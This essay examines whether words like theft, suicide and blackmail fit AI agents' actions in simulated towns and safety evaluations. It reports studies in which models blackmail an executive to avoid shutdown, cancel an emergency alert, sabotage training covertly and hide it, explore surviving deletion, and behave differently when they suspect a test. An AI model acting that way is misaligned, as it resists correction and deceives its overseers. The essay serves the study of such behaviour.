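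The law needs no special exemption for actors, because an actor who smothers Desdemona on stage has no purpose to kill and kills no one. When a prop turns out to be dangerous, the ordinary law still applies. In 2024 a New Mexico jury convicted the armourer on the film *Rust* of involuntary manslaughter after a gun on the set fired a live round and killed the cinematographer. The verdict concerned how she had handled real ammunition, and the fictional gunman's motives were irrelevant. In the cybersecurity tests, her closest counterpart is whoever was responsible for connecting the test machines to the internet.

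**Entrapment.** If police pressure somebody into a crime, a court may refuse to convict. US federal courts ask whether the defendant was already inclined to commit the crime. In 1992 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Keith Jacobson, who had ordered illegal pornography after government agents spent more than two years encouraging him by post. Some state courts instead ask whether the police methods would have tempted people who were not otherwise ready to offend. In England, a judge can stop the prosecution.

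Both American entrapment tests can be adapted into useful experiments for staged blackmail scenarios, although the researchers aren't police and nobody is on trial. Testers can rerun the scenario without the pressure to learn whether the model was already disposed to blackmail. They can also put other models, or people, through the original scenario to learn whether the pressure was excessive. An entrapment defence doesn't deny that the defendant did the act. Likewise, heavy steering by testers makes a threatening email weaker evidence of the model's propensity, but doesn't show that the email was harmless.

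### When a virtual act is the real thing

Some things people do on a computer are fully real, such as transferring money or playing chess. In *The Physical and Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, Brey (2014) offers a way to tell these cases from imitations.

Brey, a philosopher of technology, argues that a virtual apple can never be an apple, because an apple must have mass and be made of the right stuff. Virtual worlds can only simulate such things. But they can contain real money, because paper notes are money by virtue of people collectively treating them as money, and people can treat a database entry the same way. Brey calls this ontological reproduction, meaning that the virtual version really belongs to the class it resembles. Votes, contracts and ownership can exist this way, and so can a promise typed into a game's chat window.

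Arson and punching can only be simulated in a virtual world, because a fire needs something to burn and a punch needs a body. The crackle of a virtual fire could be a real sound, because computers can produce sound, but the fire would give off no heat. Stealing is on Brey's list of acts that can really take place in a virtual world, provided the act belongs to a real-world institution and not only to a simulated one. Virtual money, for instance, is real money only if its holder can move it to a bank account or buy real things with it.

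The law professor Orin Kerr reached a more restrictive conclusion about theft in the 2008 essay *Criminal Law in Virtual Worlds*. Kerr argued that courts look at what a person physically does, not at what the victim perceives on the screen, so existing law would not recognise virtual murder, threats or theft. Kerr did not want new laws for them either. A game's administrators can punish a player within the game, and Kerr would keep criminal law for harm that spreads beyond it. Brenner's *Fantasy Crime* similarly separates virtual conduct that does harm in the real world, which prosecutors can already charge as cybercrime, from conduct that does harm only in the virtual world.

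A Japanese case from that year fits Kerr's account. After a man's character in the game MapleStory divorced a woman's character, she logged in to his account and killed off his character. Police arrested her on suspicion of illegal access to a computer, and nobody proposed a murder charge.

### Stolen amulets and stolen gold

Courts in two countries have since gone further on theft than Kerr expected. In the Netherlands, a youth beat a 13-year-old boy and threatened him with a knife until the boy handed over an amulet and a mask in the online game RuneScape. The defence argued that the items were intangible and had no economic value. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the theft conviction because the items had value to the boy through "the time and energy he invested" in winning them (Associated Press, 2012).

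Lodder (2013), in *Dutch Supreme Court 2012*, questioned the theft label for three reasons. The game's producer owned the items and lost nothing, the game was designed to make such transfers impossible, and it was unclear why theft was a better description than hacking and moving data. These objections concern only the word "theft", and the beating and the threat with a knife were crimes whether or not the label was right.

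England's Court of Appeal considered a similar question about a nonviolent act in *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026). Prosecutors alleged that an employee of RuneScape's maker had got into 68 players' accounts, taken about 705 billion gold pieces and sold them for real money. They valued the gold at £543,123. The trial judge had ruled that the gold could not be stolen, partly because its supply was infinite. The appeal judges disagreed, pointing out that a manufacturer can make endless paper clips and each one is still property.

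The Court of Appeal's reasoning is useful beyond RuneScape. English law defines theft as dishonestly taking property that belongs to someone else, intending to deprive them of it permanently. The court held that "property" covers anything people would normally describe as capable of being stolen, unless there is a good reason to exclude it. Knowledge is excluded because a person who learns a secret doesn't remove it from anyone else's head. Gold pieces count as property because once one player has spent them, nobody else can. The game's terms stated that the gold was not the player's private property, but the judges held that this did not decide whether taking it could be theft.

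The ruling settled only whether the gold could be stolen. According to *If Runescape gold is property* (2026), a commentary on the judgment, the case then went back for trial. The judges also warned that other virtual items need to be examined separately.

Kerr's prediction about theft has therefore failed in the Netherlands and England, although the essay was mainly about American law. Kerr's underlying distinction holds up better. In both cases, the alleged thief used something outside the game, a knife in one and access to other people's accounts in the other, and human players lost out. The thefts in Emergence World used a command the designers had supplied, so they look more like stealing a base in baseball, which people call stealing without considering it a crime.

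### Do virtual things exist at all?

Some philosophers consider virtual objects more real than Brey does. David Chalmers holds that they are digital objects, meaning structures of data that physically exist in a computer. *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds* (Fraser, 2024) sets out his main argument, which is that virtual objects must be digital objects because they affect one another and users, and only digital objects have the power to produce those effects.

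Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman reply that virtual objects are fictional. On their account, a game is a prop for make-believe, much as the text of *Dracula* guides what its readers imagine. The library fire would then be true in the story, as Dracula's attacks are.

Fraser finds problems with both accounts. The data alone don't determine what counts as one object. If a game stored small Mario and tall Mario as two unconnected pieces of data, players would still see one Mario who grew, because that is the story. Fraser objects to the make-believe account because playing Tetris doesn't feel like imagining anything; the player simply sees blocks. Fraser proposes that virtual objects depend on the state of a computer, but that social practice helps determine what they are.

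The make-believe account also doesn't fit a town of software characters well. The library stayed shut for four hours whether or not a human was watching, and nobody has established that the models imagine anything. Defenders of the account could answer that the log is the prop and that the people who read it later do the imagining.

This dispute matters less to the choice of word than one might expect. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, argues that if Chalmers is right, the same realism should apply to objects in scientific simulations, such as simulated galaxies. That seems correct, but a simulated galaxy can exist as data without containing any actual stars. The fire can likewise be a real event in a database without a library burning, so Chalmers's realism doesn't support calling it arson in the literal sense. The dispute matters more for taking credits, because credits may need nothing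 beyond data and an agreed use.

### The punch, the theft and the fire

The table sets the three commands against the elements of the nearest human offence.

| Element | Punch | Theft of credits | Arson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that binds the actor | None; the prompt calls violence criminal | None; the prompt calls theft illegal | None; only the command's description calls it criminal |
| Conduct | A tool call | A tool call | A tool call |
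| Circumstances | No human body | Transferable credits, but no person who owns them apart from the company | No physical building |
| Result | No bodily injury | One character loses credits and another gains them | A simulated place closes for four hours |
| Mental element | Not established | Dishonesty and intent to deprive not established | Purpose to destroy a building not established |
| Defence worth considering | None needed without an injury | Necessity, or a belief in a right to the credits | None needed without a fire |

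Theft comes closest to the literal meaning of the word. After a successful call, the victim has fewer credits and can't spend the missing ones, and RuneScape gold differed from mere knowledge in the same way. The loss can also be serious within the town, because a character that can't pay to recharge eventually dies, whereas arson has no comparable effect.

Credits arguably buy something real. Every turn a character takes uses computing power, which costs money, so a credit that keeps a character going leads to real spending. This is the best case for using the word literally, and it might satisfy Brey's condition that virtual money must buy real things.

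But Emergence AI does the spending. A theft moves credits between two characters that the company runs, and in four of the towns the thief and the victim were also the same model. The company loses nothing by the transfer, so in law it resembles an owner moving their own money. Lodder had a similar worry about RuneScape, but it applies more strongly here, because in that case a boy had lost his amulet. Akkil and colleagues also describe no way to sell credits outside the town, whereas the English judges relied heavily on the trade in gold for real money.

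If each character belonged to a different customer who had paid for its credits, a theft would cost a person money, and most of the missing circumstances would be present. But no change in who owns the database would make the arson command start a fire, which is another reason to count thefts and arsons separately.

### A tax collector in the Grok town

Flora's theft from Anchor on the first day in the Grok town shows what the elements of a crime add to a record. Before the theft, Flora made a threat that included the words "tax evaders pay first". Afterward, Anchor called Flora a thief and demanded double the amount back.

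The facts within the story fit the word "theft" fairly well. One character took something another held, apparently without permission, and the victim objected at once. But Flora described this as collecting a tax. In English law, theft requires dishonesty, and a person who honestly believes they have a legal right to take property is not dishonest. A lawyer for a human Flora would first ask whether the town had passed a tax, whether Flora had any authority to collect it, and whether Flora believed any of this or just wanted a pretext.

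The published excerpt doesn't contain the answers to those questions, so a writer can say only that Flora took Anchor's credits with the town's theft command after accusing Anchor of evading tax. If someone checks the full log and finds that no tax existed, "stole" becomes a better description of what happened in the story. It still wouldn't describe an offence, because no person lost any property.

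Other thefts may raise the question of necessity. Some legal systems excuse a person who does a lesser harm to avoid a greater one, though English judges have been reluctant to excuse theft by people in need. When a character is about to run out of energy, taking a neighbour's credits is one of the few ways the designers have given it to keep going. A writer who calls this "theft" should mention the character's energy level, just as a court reporter would mention that a shoplifter had taken bread.

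### Who would answer for a real theft

If one customer's agent drained another customer's account in the version of the town where customers pay for their characters' credits, the victim would be human. Legal scholars disagree about whether the agent itself could be the offender.

The law professor Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that an AI agent could be criminally liable. Hallevy described three routes to liability. First, a customer who tells the agent to steal is using it as a tool, and is as guilty as if they had committed the theft themselves. Second, a programmer or user who should have foreseen the theft may be liable for it as a natural and probable consequence of their conduct. Third, the agent itself may be directly liable if it carried out the forbidden conduct with the required mental state. Hallevy thought this possible because the law already punishes corporations and because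 knowledge, as Hallevy defined it, means taking in facts and understanding them. Hallevy proposed deleting the software as a counterpart to the death penalty.

The argument depends on that thin definition of knowledge, which many programs meet because it requires only that a system process information and respond suitably. If understanding requires something closer to a human grasp of what one is doing, the hardest question is still whether an AI agent has it. The comparison with corporations doesn't settle this, because a court can usually find a corporation's knowledge in the minds of its staff.

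Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch examined the case for punishment more sceptically in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focused mainly on harms for which no individual human is sufficiently to blame. Punishing an AI system in such cases might express society's condemnation, and might give its developers a reason to be careful, since they would lose a valuable product. Abbott and Sarch concluded that punishment was not incoherent in principle. But they thought it would create serious practical and conceptual problems, and that more modest changes to criminal and civil law, aimed at people, would be better.

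In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards of behaviour, such as reasonable care, rather than by their intentions, and place responsibility on the people and companies that design and use them. For the drained account, a court would ask what precautions the customer and the developer had taken, not whether the agent wanted the credits. This is the most practical of the positions for now, because precautions leave evidence that a court knows how to assess, while a model's intentions are still in dispute. However, offences that require purpose, such as theft, become hard to apply when no human had the purpose, so a serious loss might lead only to a civil claim.

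In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should try to prevent harm by building agents that obey the law even when their users tell them not to. They also argue that the law could impose duties on an agent without making it a legal person or giving it rights. On this view, the agent in the example should refuse to drain the account, whoever gave the order.

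These positions would describe the same event differently. If Hallevy is right, "the agent committed theft" could one day be literally true. On Ayres and Balkin's approach, that sentence names the wrong subject, and a reporter should ask about the customer and the developer. O'Keefe and colleagues allow "the agent broke the law" to mean that the agent breached a duty, without implying that it is guilty or deserves punishment.

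None of them makes the library fire an offence, since no human law forbids closing a simulated library. An agent built to follow the law could use the arson command repeatedly, as long as it correctly believed the library was simulated. If it was mistaken, as the models in the cybersecurity tests were about their targets, its intention to follow the law would not protect anyone.

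## What calling a deletion a suicide requires

Calling a death a suicide makes a claim about the state of mind of the person who died, who can no longer be asked about it. Using the word for a character in a simulated town also assumes that something died. The word no longer accuses anyone of an offence, though people still speak of "committing" suicide because it was a crime in England until 1961.

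### How coroners and scholars use the word

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defines suicide as death caused by self-directed injurious behaviour with intent to die as a result. A climber who falls to their death while showing off did not intend to die, so the death is an accident. Someone who injures themselves intending to die but survives has attempted suicide.

Coroners have to apply definitions of suicide to people they never met. *Operational Criteria for the Determination of Suicide* (Rosenberg et al., 1988) sets out a standard meant to make American death certificates more consistent. It requires evidence that the injury was self-inflicted and that the person wanted to die and understood the probable consequences. Evidence of intent can be explicit, such as a statement, or implicit, such as a farewell, expressions of hopelessness, a serious recent loss, unexpected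 preparations for death or precautions against rescue. Coroners rely heavily on implicit evidence because most people who die by suicide leave no note.

People don't need to be certain to call an AI agent's deletion a suicide. In *Maughan*, a 2020 case about a prisoner's death, the UK Supreme Court held that a coroner in England and Wales can record suicide if it is more likely than not. If the evidence falls short of that, the coroner can record an open conclusion. People who label the acts of AI agents rarely use that option.

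In *Suicide* (1897), the sociologist Émile Durkheim left intent out of the definition. He counted as suicide any death that results from the victim's own act, or failure to act, if the victim knew what the result would be. He thought intent was too private for an observer to establish. The drawback of this looser definition is that a soldier who accepts certain death to save a regiment counts as a suicide.

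Many philosophers find that result wrong, and Michael Cholbi's entry "Suicide" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* surveys the dispute. A soldier who falls on a grenade to shield others foresees dying but would be delighted to survive. Coerced deaths are also disputed. An Athenian court sentenced Socrates to death by poison, and he drank it himself. R. G. Frey argued in 1978 that this was suicide because Socrates drank the poison knowingly and intentionally, but Tom Beauchamp's definition generally excludes people who are coerced into the act. Socrates's case is relevant to Mira's because other residents also voted on her fate.

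### Can an animal die by suicide?

People have long argued about whether the word "suicide" can apply to anything that isn't human. Victorian newspapers printed stories of dogs that drowned themselves or starved on their owners' graves. Durkheim objected that a grieving dog stops eating because it has lost its appetite, and does not foresee that it will die.

In *Can Nonhuman Animals Commit Suicide?* (2017), the philosopher David Peña-Guzmán argued that self-destructive behaviour lies on a continuum, with no sharp line between humans and other animals, and that some animals may have the mental capacities suicide requires. The argument has some force, because many human suicides are impulsive, and a definition that requires calm reflection on mortality would exclude some of them too.

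Critics reply that an animal can harm itself, even fatally, without any idea of death, and that an animal without that idea can't be trying to die. The strength of this objection depends on how much an idea of death must include. Susana Monsó, a philosopher who studies how animals understand death, has defended a minimal version, in which an animal needs to grasp only that a dead individual no longer does what living ones do and that this is permanent. Some animals might understand this about a companion's body, but to try to die, they would also have to apply it to themselves and act on it.

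A language model can write fluently about mortality, but it is unclear whether anything in the simulation can die. An animal certainly can, and the doubt there is about what it understands. The continuity argument does not extend to language models either, because it rests on nervous systems and stress responses that humans share with other mammals and that models lack. The critics' demand for evidence of understanding beyond the behaviour itself still applies. For a model, that has to mean evidence beyond fluent sentences about death, because it learned to write from people who understood the subject.

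### What is on record about Mira

In the mixed town, Mira was a behaviour analyst played by Gemini 3 Flash. Akkil and colleagues report in their blog post that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after governance and relationships in the town broke down. They quote its diary, in which Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". They describe the case as a milestone for research on groups of agents.

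According to ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026), Mira and Flora had named each other as romantic partners and set fire to the town hall, a pier and an office tower before Mira ended the relationship. Mira's last message to Flora was "See you in the permanent archive". ThePrint, citing The Guardian, adds that other agents, worried about the pair's behaviour, had drafted an "agent removal act" that made the deletion possible. The business news site Verdict reports that Mira voted to remove Flora as well as itself.

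The designers provided the means of removal, though the act may have been the agents' idea. Akkil and colleagues list two ways to die in the town: running out of energy and losing a governance vote. Any agent at the town hall can draft a proposal, which passes with 70% approval. The Town Hall Administrator, a separate language-model agent that the residents can't see, then carries out the decision, which can include removing a resident.

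Mira can't have done this alone, because the town's constitution requires 70% of all agents to support the proposal. Three characters survived to the end of the run, so at least four, including Mira, were alive at the time of the vote. With four agents, the proposal needed three votes, so at least two others must have supported it. If all ten were still alive, at least six others must have. Elsewhere the paper describes the electorate as the eligible agents who are present, which could make these numbers smaller.

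The paper ought to be the most detailed source for Mira's case, but its three example trajectories instead cover law-making in the Claude town, the first day's fighting in the Grok town, and Kade's retaliation against Flora. The omission doesn't cast doubt on whether the vote happened, but it leaves readers with only one line of the diary entry and no tally or date for the decisive vote. The project's code page links to a replay of the mixed town, which is the best place to start for anyone planning to write about Mira.

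From these sources, a plain record would read like this:

In the mixed town, residents voted on a proposal to remove the character Mira, a behaviour analyst played by Gemini 3 Flash. Mira's vote in favour took the proposal past the 70% threshold, and Mira described the vote in its diary as an act of agency. A part of the software called the Town Hall Administrator carries out such removals. According to press reports, other agents had drafted the removal rule, and Mira sent Flora a farewell.

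### What ended and what continued

At a minimum, removal means that the software stopped building prompts for Mira. The character took no more turns, and its neighbours could no longer talk to it.

Mira's deletion did not affect Gemini 3 Flash. It continued to play her neighbours in the mixed town for as long as they lasted, and Google's customers could still use it for other work. The log also survived, because the software stores all of an agent's actions, votes, dialogue and written memories, and other characters had their own memories of Mira.

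There were also four other Miras, because every town began with the same ten characters. The Gemini town's Mira had the same role and ran on the same model, and it was still active when that run ended. Someone who says that Gemini's Mira killed itself has to specify which one. The most precise answer is a single history, made up of the memories and relationships one character had accumulated in one town, and that history stopped growing.

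Even that history may not have ended for good. Akkil and colleagues class the deletion of an agent as irreversible, which is true under the town's rules because a removed character has no way to return. But they explain that anyone with the prompt template, the role description and the recorded state of the town can rebuild an agent's full prompt for any turn. If the company kept Mira's state, it could probably give the character another turn. Akkil and colleagues don't say whether removal erased the character's memories.

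Other residents treated the town's dead as gone. Lovely, a character played by Claude, placed 47 bricks in a five-column monument to agents that had died earlier in the run. The monument is good evidence of what death meant in the story, but it can't settle whether a death occurred outside the story.

### The word, condition by condition

For a deletion to be a suicide, it must first be a death. This deletion wasn't a death in the ordinary sense, because no organism stopped living. A broader sense might include the permanent end of any individual with its own history. Whether the character died in that sense depends on whether Emergence AI could restore it. When doctors restart a person's heart, most of us wouldn't say the person had died, because we expect death to be final.

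The person must also have brought about their own death. Mira voted for the deletion by calling the voting command, but other agents cast the remaining votes and a different program carried out the result. The law in several countries distinguishes assisted suicide, in which the patient takes the final step, from euthanasia, in which a doctor takes it at the patient's request. Mira's case falls on the euthanasia side of that distinction, or is closer still to that of a defendant who joins the jury and votes for conviction.

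Mira's vote may not have been necessary. It was "decisive" in that the proposal passed when Mira voted, but if Mira had voted against, another resident might have supplied the missing vote an hour later. Mira's part would be much more important if a tally showed that every other agent had already voted and the proposal was one vote short.

It is harder to judge whether Mira knew what the result would be. The prompt includes a warning to every agent, in capital letters, that it will die if its energy reaches zero, but the published version doesn't explain what happens to a character that loses a vote. Under the constitution, agents may "evolve, fork, rename, or redefine themselves", which hardly suggests that an identity ends permanently. This also makes the farewell ambiguous. The town has a real archive, with commands for publishing and searching, so "see you in the permanent archive" could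 be a poetic goodbye or a remark about where Mira's records would be.

华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese news item that credits Bloomberg, reports that agents in the company's second simulation explored ways to survive deletion when they thought humans might shut down the experiment. An agent that believes it can survive deletion is not trying to die when it votes to be deleted. Nothing published shows which view of deletion, if any, Mira's model was writing from.

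Mira said farewell, had just lost a relationship, and left a written explanation. In a human case, a coroner would take these very seriously as evidence of intent, because the coroner already knows that the deceased was a person who could die and could want to. A language model may write such a note only because that kind of text usually comes at this point in a story about doomed lovers. The diary line also mentions only preserving coherence, not wanting to die.

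Mira's role suggests another explanation. Its instructions were to run social experiments, "engineer interactions" between agents and document the results. Akkil and colleagues report that it also tested whether billboard posts could change what the human operators believed. A character with that job might vote for its own removal to see what the others would do. But the prompt gives every agent the ultimate goal "to live, explore, thrive", and the vote went directly against the goal to live. This conflict is the best reason to find the case interesting, because it counts against the idea that the model was simply following an instruction.

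Finally, definitions like Beauchamp's require that nobody else forced the act. The other residents were voting to remove Mira, and the constitution treats failing to vote as a breach of civic duty. Mira could still have voted against removal, so "coerced" would be too strong. But a person who agrees to a punishment their neighbours are about to impose is in a different position from one who acts alone and unprompted.

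The literal claim therefore fails the first two conditions, whatever the model understood or wanted. "Suicide" is easier to defend as a description of the plot, though "Mira consented to its own execution" would fit the events better.

### Agents that ran out of energy

Neither Verdict nor ThePrint used the word "suicide" for the ten GPT-5-mini characters that died after neglecting to keep their energy up. But there is a surprisingly good case for calling their deaths suicides under Durkheim's definition. It includes deaths from a failure to act, provided the victim knows the result, and the software showed these agents the warning about running out of energy every turn.

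The ten deaths meet Durkheim's test if having a sentence in the prompt counts as knowing it. If it doesn't, Mira's ability to produce a sentence about its own removal isn't enough to show understanding either. A writer who calls Mira's removal a suicide and the GPT-5-mini deaths a malfunction needs evidence, beyond the quality of the prose, that the two models differed in what they understood.

Incompetence is the likelier explanation for the deaths in the GPT-5-mini town. Akkil and colleagues measured the share of the 117 standard, non-criminal commands that at least three agents in a town had used. It was 21% in the GPT-5-mini town and 56% in the Grok town, where the characters died sooner, so early death doesn't explain the low figure. The GPT-5-mini agents also never cast a vote. They seem to have been generally bad at functioning in the town, including at staying alive.

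The Mira in the Grok town is a stranger case. It had about 15 credits but never used them to recharge, even while it was begging for one more. If a person starved with plenty of food at hand, a coroner would suspect suicide. But this Mira was asking for rescue, which is evidence against a wish to die, and the model may not have connected its credit balance with its energy. Since the Grok characters all died within four days, this Mira arguably did more to cause its own end than the one in the headlines.

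The published survival figures count a character as dead whether the town voted it out or it forgot to recharge. "Seven agents died" in the mixed town is therefore accurate by the town's rules, but it doesn't show how many of them chose to die.

### The robot on the stairs

In June 2024 a robot that carried documents around the city council building in Gumi, South Korea, fell down the stairs and broke. Witnesses had seen it circling in one place, as if something was there. Local media asked why such a diligent official had done it, and news outlets abroad called the fall the country's first robot suicide, some of them as a joke. The council said the manufacturer would examine the pieces.

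The robot's case is closer to suicide than Mira's in one respect, because a physical object was destroyed and its own movement took it over the edge. But there was no evidence that it knew what would happen or intended it. A robot that circles and then falls has most likely lost track of its location because of a faulty sensor or a bad map. The circling looked like hesitation because people who circle at the top of a staircase are often deciding what to do.

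Observers read a motive into the robot's movement. Mira's model generated text that gave a motive, which makes the story more persuasive. In both cases, someone still has to look first for an ordinary technical explanation, in the robot's navigation data or in the prompts and messages that Mira received before the vote.

### Three ways to put it

"Mira voted for its own removal" describes a logged command and its target, and adds almost nothing to the record. A reader can check it against the list of votes. Its one weakness is that "removal" sounds administrative, so readers may not realise that the character never came back.

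The company's term, "self-termination", adds the claim that the agent caused the ending. It leaves out the other voters and the administrator, so it overstates Mira's role. The word is also ambiguous, because in software "terminate" means to end a process. Every agent in the town had to finish each turn by calling a command named `set_mood_and_terminate`. Verdict quotes the company's claim to the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate". That claim holds only if the definition excludes the many programs that shut themselves down by design when they finish a job.

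Calling a deletion a suicide implies a death and a wish to die. It also suggests the reasons people end their lives, such as despair, illness and grief. ThePrint supplies such a motive when it describes Mira as sad and unable to find a reason to go on, but the diary line the company published doesn't mention sadness.

A simple test is to apply the same words to a related event. If Mira also voted to remove Flora, as Verdict reports, then a writer who calls one vote a suicide should be ready to call the other an attempted killing. In the second simulation, according to 华尔街见闻, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The quotation marks suggest that the writer doubted the word, and there is at least as much reason to put them around Mira's "suicide".

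### If an AI system could have welfare

Some researchers think that ending an AI system could matter for the system's own sake. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should begin preparing for it. They don't claim that today's systems definitely are. Partly because of this uncertainty, Anthropic committed in 2025 to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

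This is a fair reason not to treat every deletion as trivial. It doesn't make "suicide" more accurate, because a death can matter without being self-inflicted. It also raises the question of whether the model or the character with its memories would have the welfare. If it is the model, Mira's removal harmed nothing, since the weights were untouched. If it is the character, the GPT-5-mini characters deserve as much concern as Mira, even though they left no memorable last words. So do the 23 characters in the Claude, Gemini and mixed towns that were still active when the runs ended, because the software stopped giving them turns too, although the paper counts them as alive.

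Someone who takes the possibility seriously would do better to ask the company whether it kept the characters' memories than to argue for a more dramatic word. If it did, restarting the characters would at least remain an option.

### The people who read the story

The other reason for care is that some readers have thought about ending their own lives. The World Health Organization's *Preventing Suicide: A Resource for Media Professionals*, updated in 2023, advises journalists against sensational language, single-cause explanations and presenting suicide as a solution to problems. It also asks them to say where people can find help. Many guidelines prefer "died by suicide" to "committed suicide" because "committed" has an old association with crime.

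Some evidence supports this advice. A 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ* by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% in the period after media reports of a celebrity's suicide, but found no clear rise after general reporting on suicide. The evidence on fiction is more disputed. One study linked the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* to an increase in suicides among young Americans, but a later reanalysis questioned that link. The WHO nevertheless has separate guidance for people who work in film and theatre, which is probably the closer model for a story about a simulated character.

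Nobody has shown that stories about AI agents have such an effect, and a software character is very different from a celebrity. But the Mira story contains several things the guidance warns about: a romance, a break-up that seems to fully explain the deletion, and a quotable farewell. The diary line presents deletion as a dignified way to stay in control, and the company's blog post repeats the line as the high point of a milestone.

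A reporter loses little by leaving "suicide" out of the headline, since "AI agent votes for its own deletion" is just as strange and is accurate. A reporter who still wants the word, for instance because the company used it in an interview, can attribute it and explain how the vote worked. The article should then also give the helpline details that a story about a person's suicide would include.

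## Whether the agent took the scenario to be real

An actor who stabs a colleague with a retractable stage knife is not attacking anyone. This is still true if somebody has swapped the prop for a kitchen knife, because the actor expected the blade to slide into the handle. Calling him an attacker implies that he believed the knife was real.

Words like "blackmail" and "murder" make the same kind of claim about an agent. To take a scenario to be real, an agent would have to represent four things, meaning that it holds the information in some form that can affect what it does:

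1. There is a victim, such as an executive with a marriage and a job to lose.
2. The act would harm that victim.
3. The act is against the rules.
4. The situation is not a game, a story or a test.

The first three conditions can also hold in a thriller. A model that threatens to tell a man's wife about his affair has combined the first two, at least as a novelist would, and the prompt often supplies the third. Most of the dispute is therefore about the fourth, whether the agent took the scenario to be real, which is also the hardest to determine from a log.

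### The blackmail study

The blackmail case comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in staged office scenarios. An earlier test of one model, Claude Opus 4, had already made headlines. As the programmer Simon Willison noted, the larger study stressed that the problem was not unique to Anthropic's models.

In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Its system prompt gives it a goal. Emails in its inbox show that the company's new direction conflicts with that goal, that an executive named Kyle plans to shut Alex down at 5pm that day, and that Kyle is having an affair. To blackmail Kyle, the model has to connect the deadline with the affair and write the threatening email without being told to.

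The designers closed off the gentler ways for the agent to protect its goal. Fortune (2025) described the earlier Claude test as leaving only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and quoted Anthropic's acknowledgement that real deployments usually offer "much more nuanced alternatives". The lack of options also affects whether the agent would believe the scenario, because an inbox in which so much bears on one man's secret and one deadline looks like a set-up, and a human assistant might well suspect a prank.

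iAfrica, a news site, listed blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers left OpenAI's o3 out of the main results because it misread the prompt, and in an adapted version it blackmailed 9% of the time. Leaving it out was the right decision. If a model hasn't worked out what Kyle is about to do, its failure to blackmail him isn't restraint.

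In a lethal variant, the executive is stuck in a server room that is running out of oxygen, and the agent can cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. VentureBeat wrote that the systems "deliberately chose harmful actions", including some that could lead to a person's death. Calling the choice deliberate assumes that the model thought there was a person in the room. The lethal variant is also harder to believe than the email one, since companies don't normally let an email assistant cancel a call for help. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, points out more generally that a high-stakes task can itself reveal that a scenario is a test, because a model could reasonably doubt that anyone would entrust it with that task.

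### Fifty-five per cent against six and a half

Anthropic's researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting in the blackmail scenario, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed Kyle in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test.

The runs the model labelled as tests contain by far the least blackmail, which makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as a result of the model recognizing that the scenario is fictional. If the labels are sincere, the study may even understate what the model would do outside a test. "Attempted blackmail" would also then be a fairer term for the first group of runs, since the law of attempts goes by what the defendant believed.

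But nobody randomly assigned beliefs to the runs. The model wrote both the email and its verdict on whether the scenario was real in the same text, so the same factor could have made both more likely. For example, a run heading for a dramatic ending is also more likely to include a sentence about how real the stakes are.

Asking a model whether a scenario is real can also make it suspect a test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of agents that cover up crimes for their employers, queried four models ten times each with an added instruction to state whether they were in a deployment or an evaluation. GPT 5.2 answered "evaluation" seven times and was unsure the other three. The transcripts contained evidence that models treated the added instruction as a sign of being tested. A model's answer is therefore poor evidence of how it interpreted the scenario when nobody asked, and the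 same caution applies to the 55% and 6.5% figures.

### What newer models did

Anthropic has since greatly reduced the blackmail rate and published an explanation of why it was so high. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace it to Claude 4's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat without tools. They suggest that when the model was given an inbox and a deadline, it took the prompt to be the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave.

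Some of their experiments support this. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the rate under its own name was still quite high. Extra training on documents about Claude's intended character, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, cut a blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not mention blackmail.

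A low score on this test no longer proves much by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero after Anthropic trained it on invented scenarios built like the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Because the test is famous, a newer model may also have read about Kyle. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the study's publication, so those models could not have recognised the test.

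In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on different scenarios. In one, an agent works for an AI lab that is about to train away a model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent has objected and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The only other model to hide sabotage was Kimi K2.6, in one run.

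Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model that most often wrote that it might be in a test, in 12 of the 20 runs. It sabotaged the training covertly in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). With so few runs, that difference is too small to be meaningful, and it doesn't resemble the gap in the blackmail study. Any link between a model's suspicion and its conduct doesn't seem to be the same for every model and scenario.

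The transcript that Lynch and colleagues examine most closely shows how hard it is to establish whether an agent believed a scenario was real. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would alert its colleagues, so it planted a file of zeros where the training program would load it. It then posted a summary reporting success. It admitted the change only when Maya, the project lead, asked about it directly, and it never mentioned a test anywhere in the transcript.

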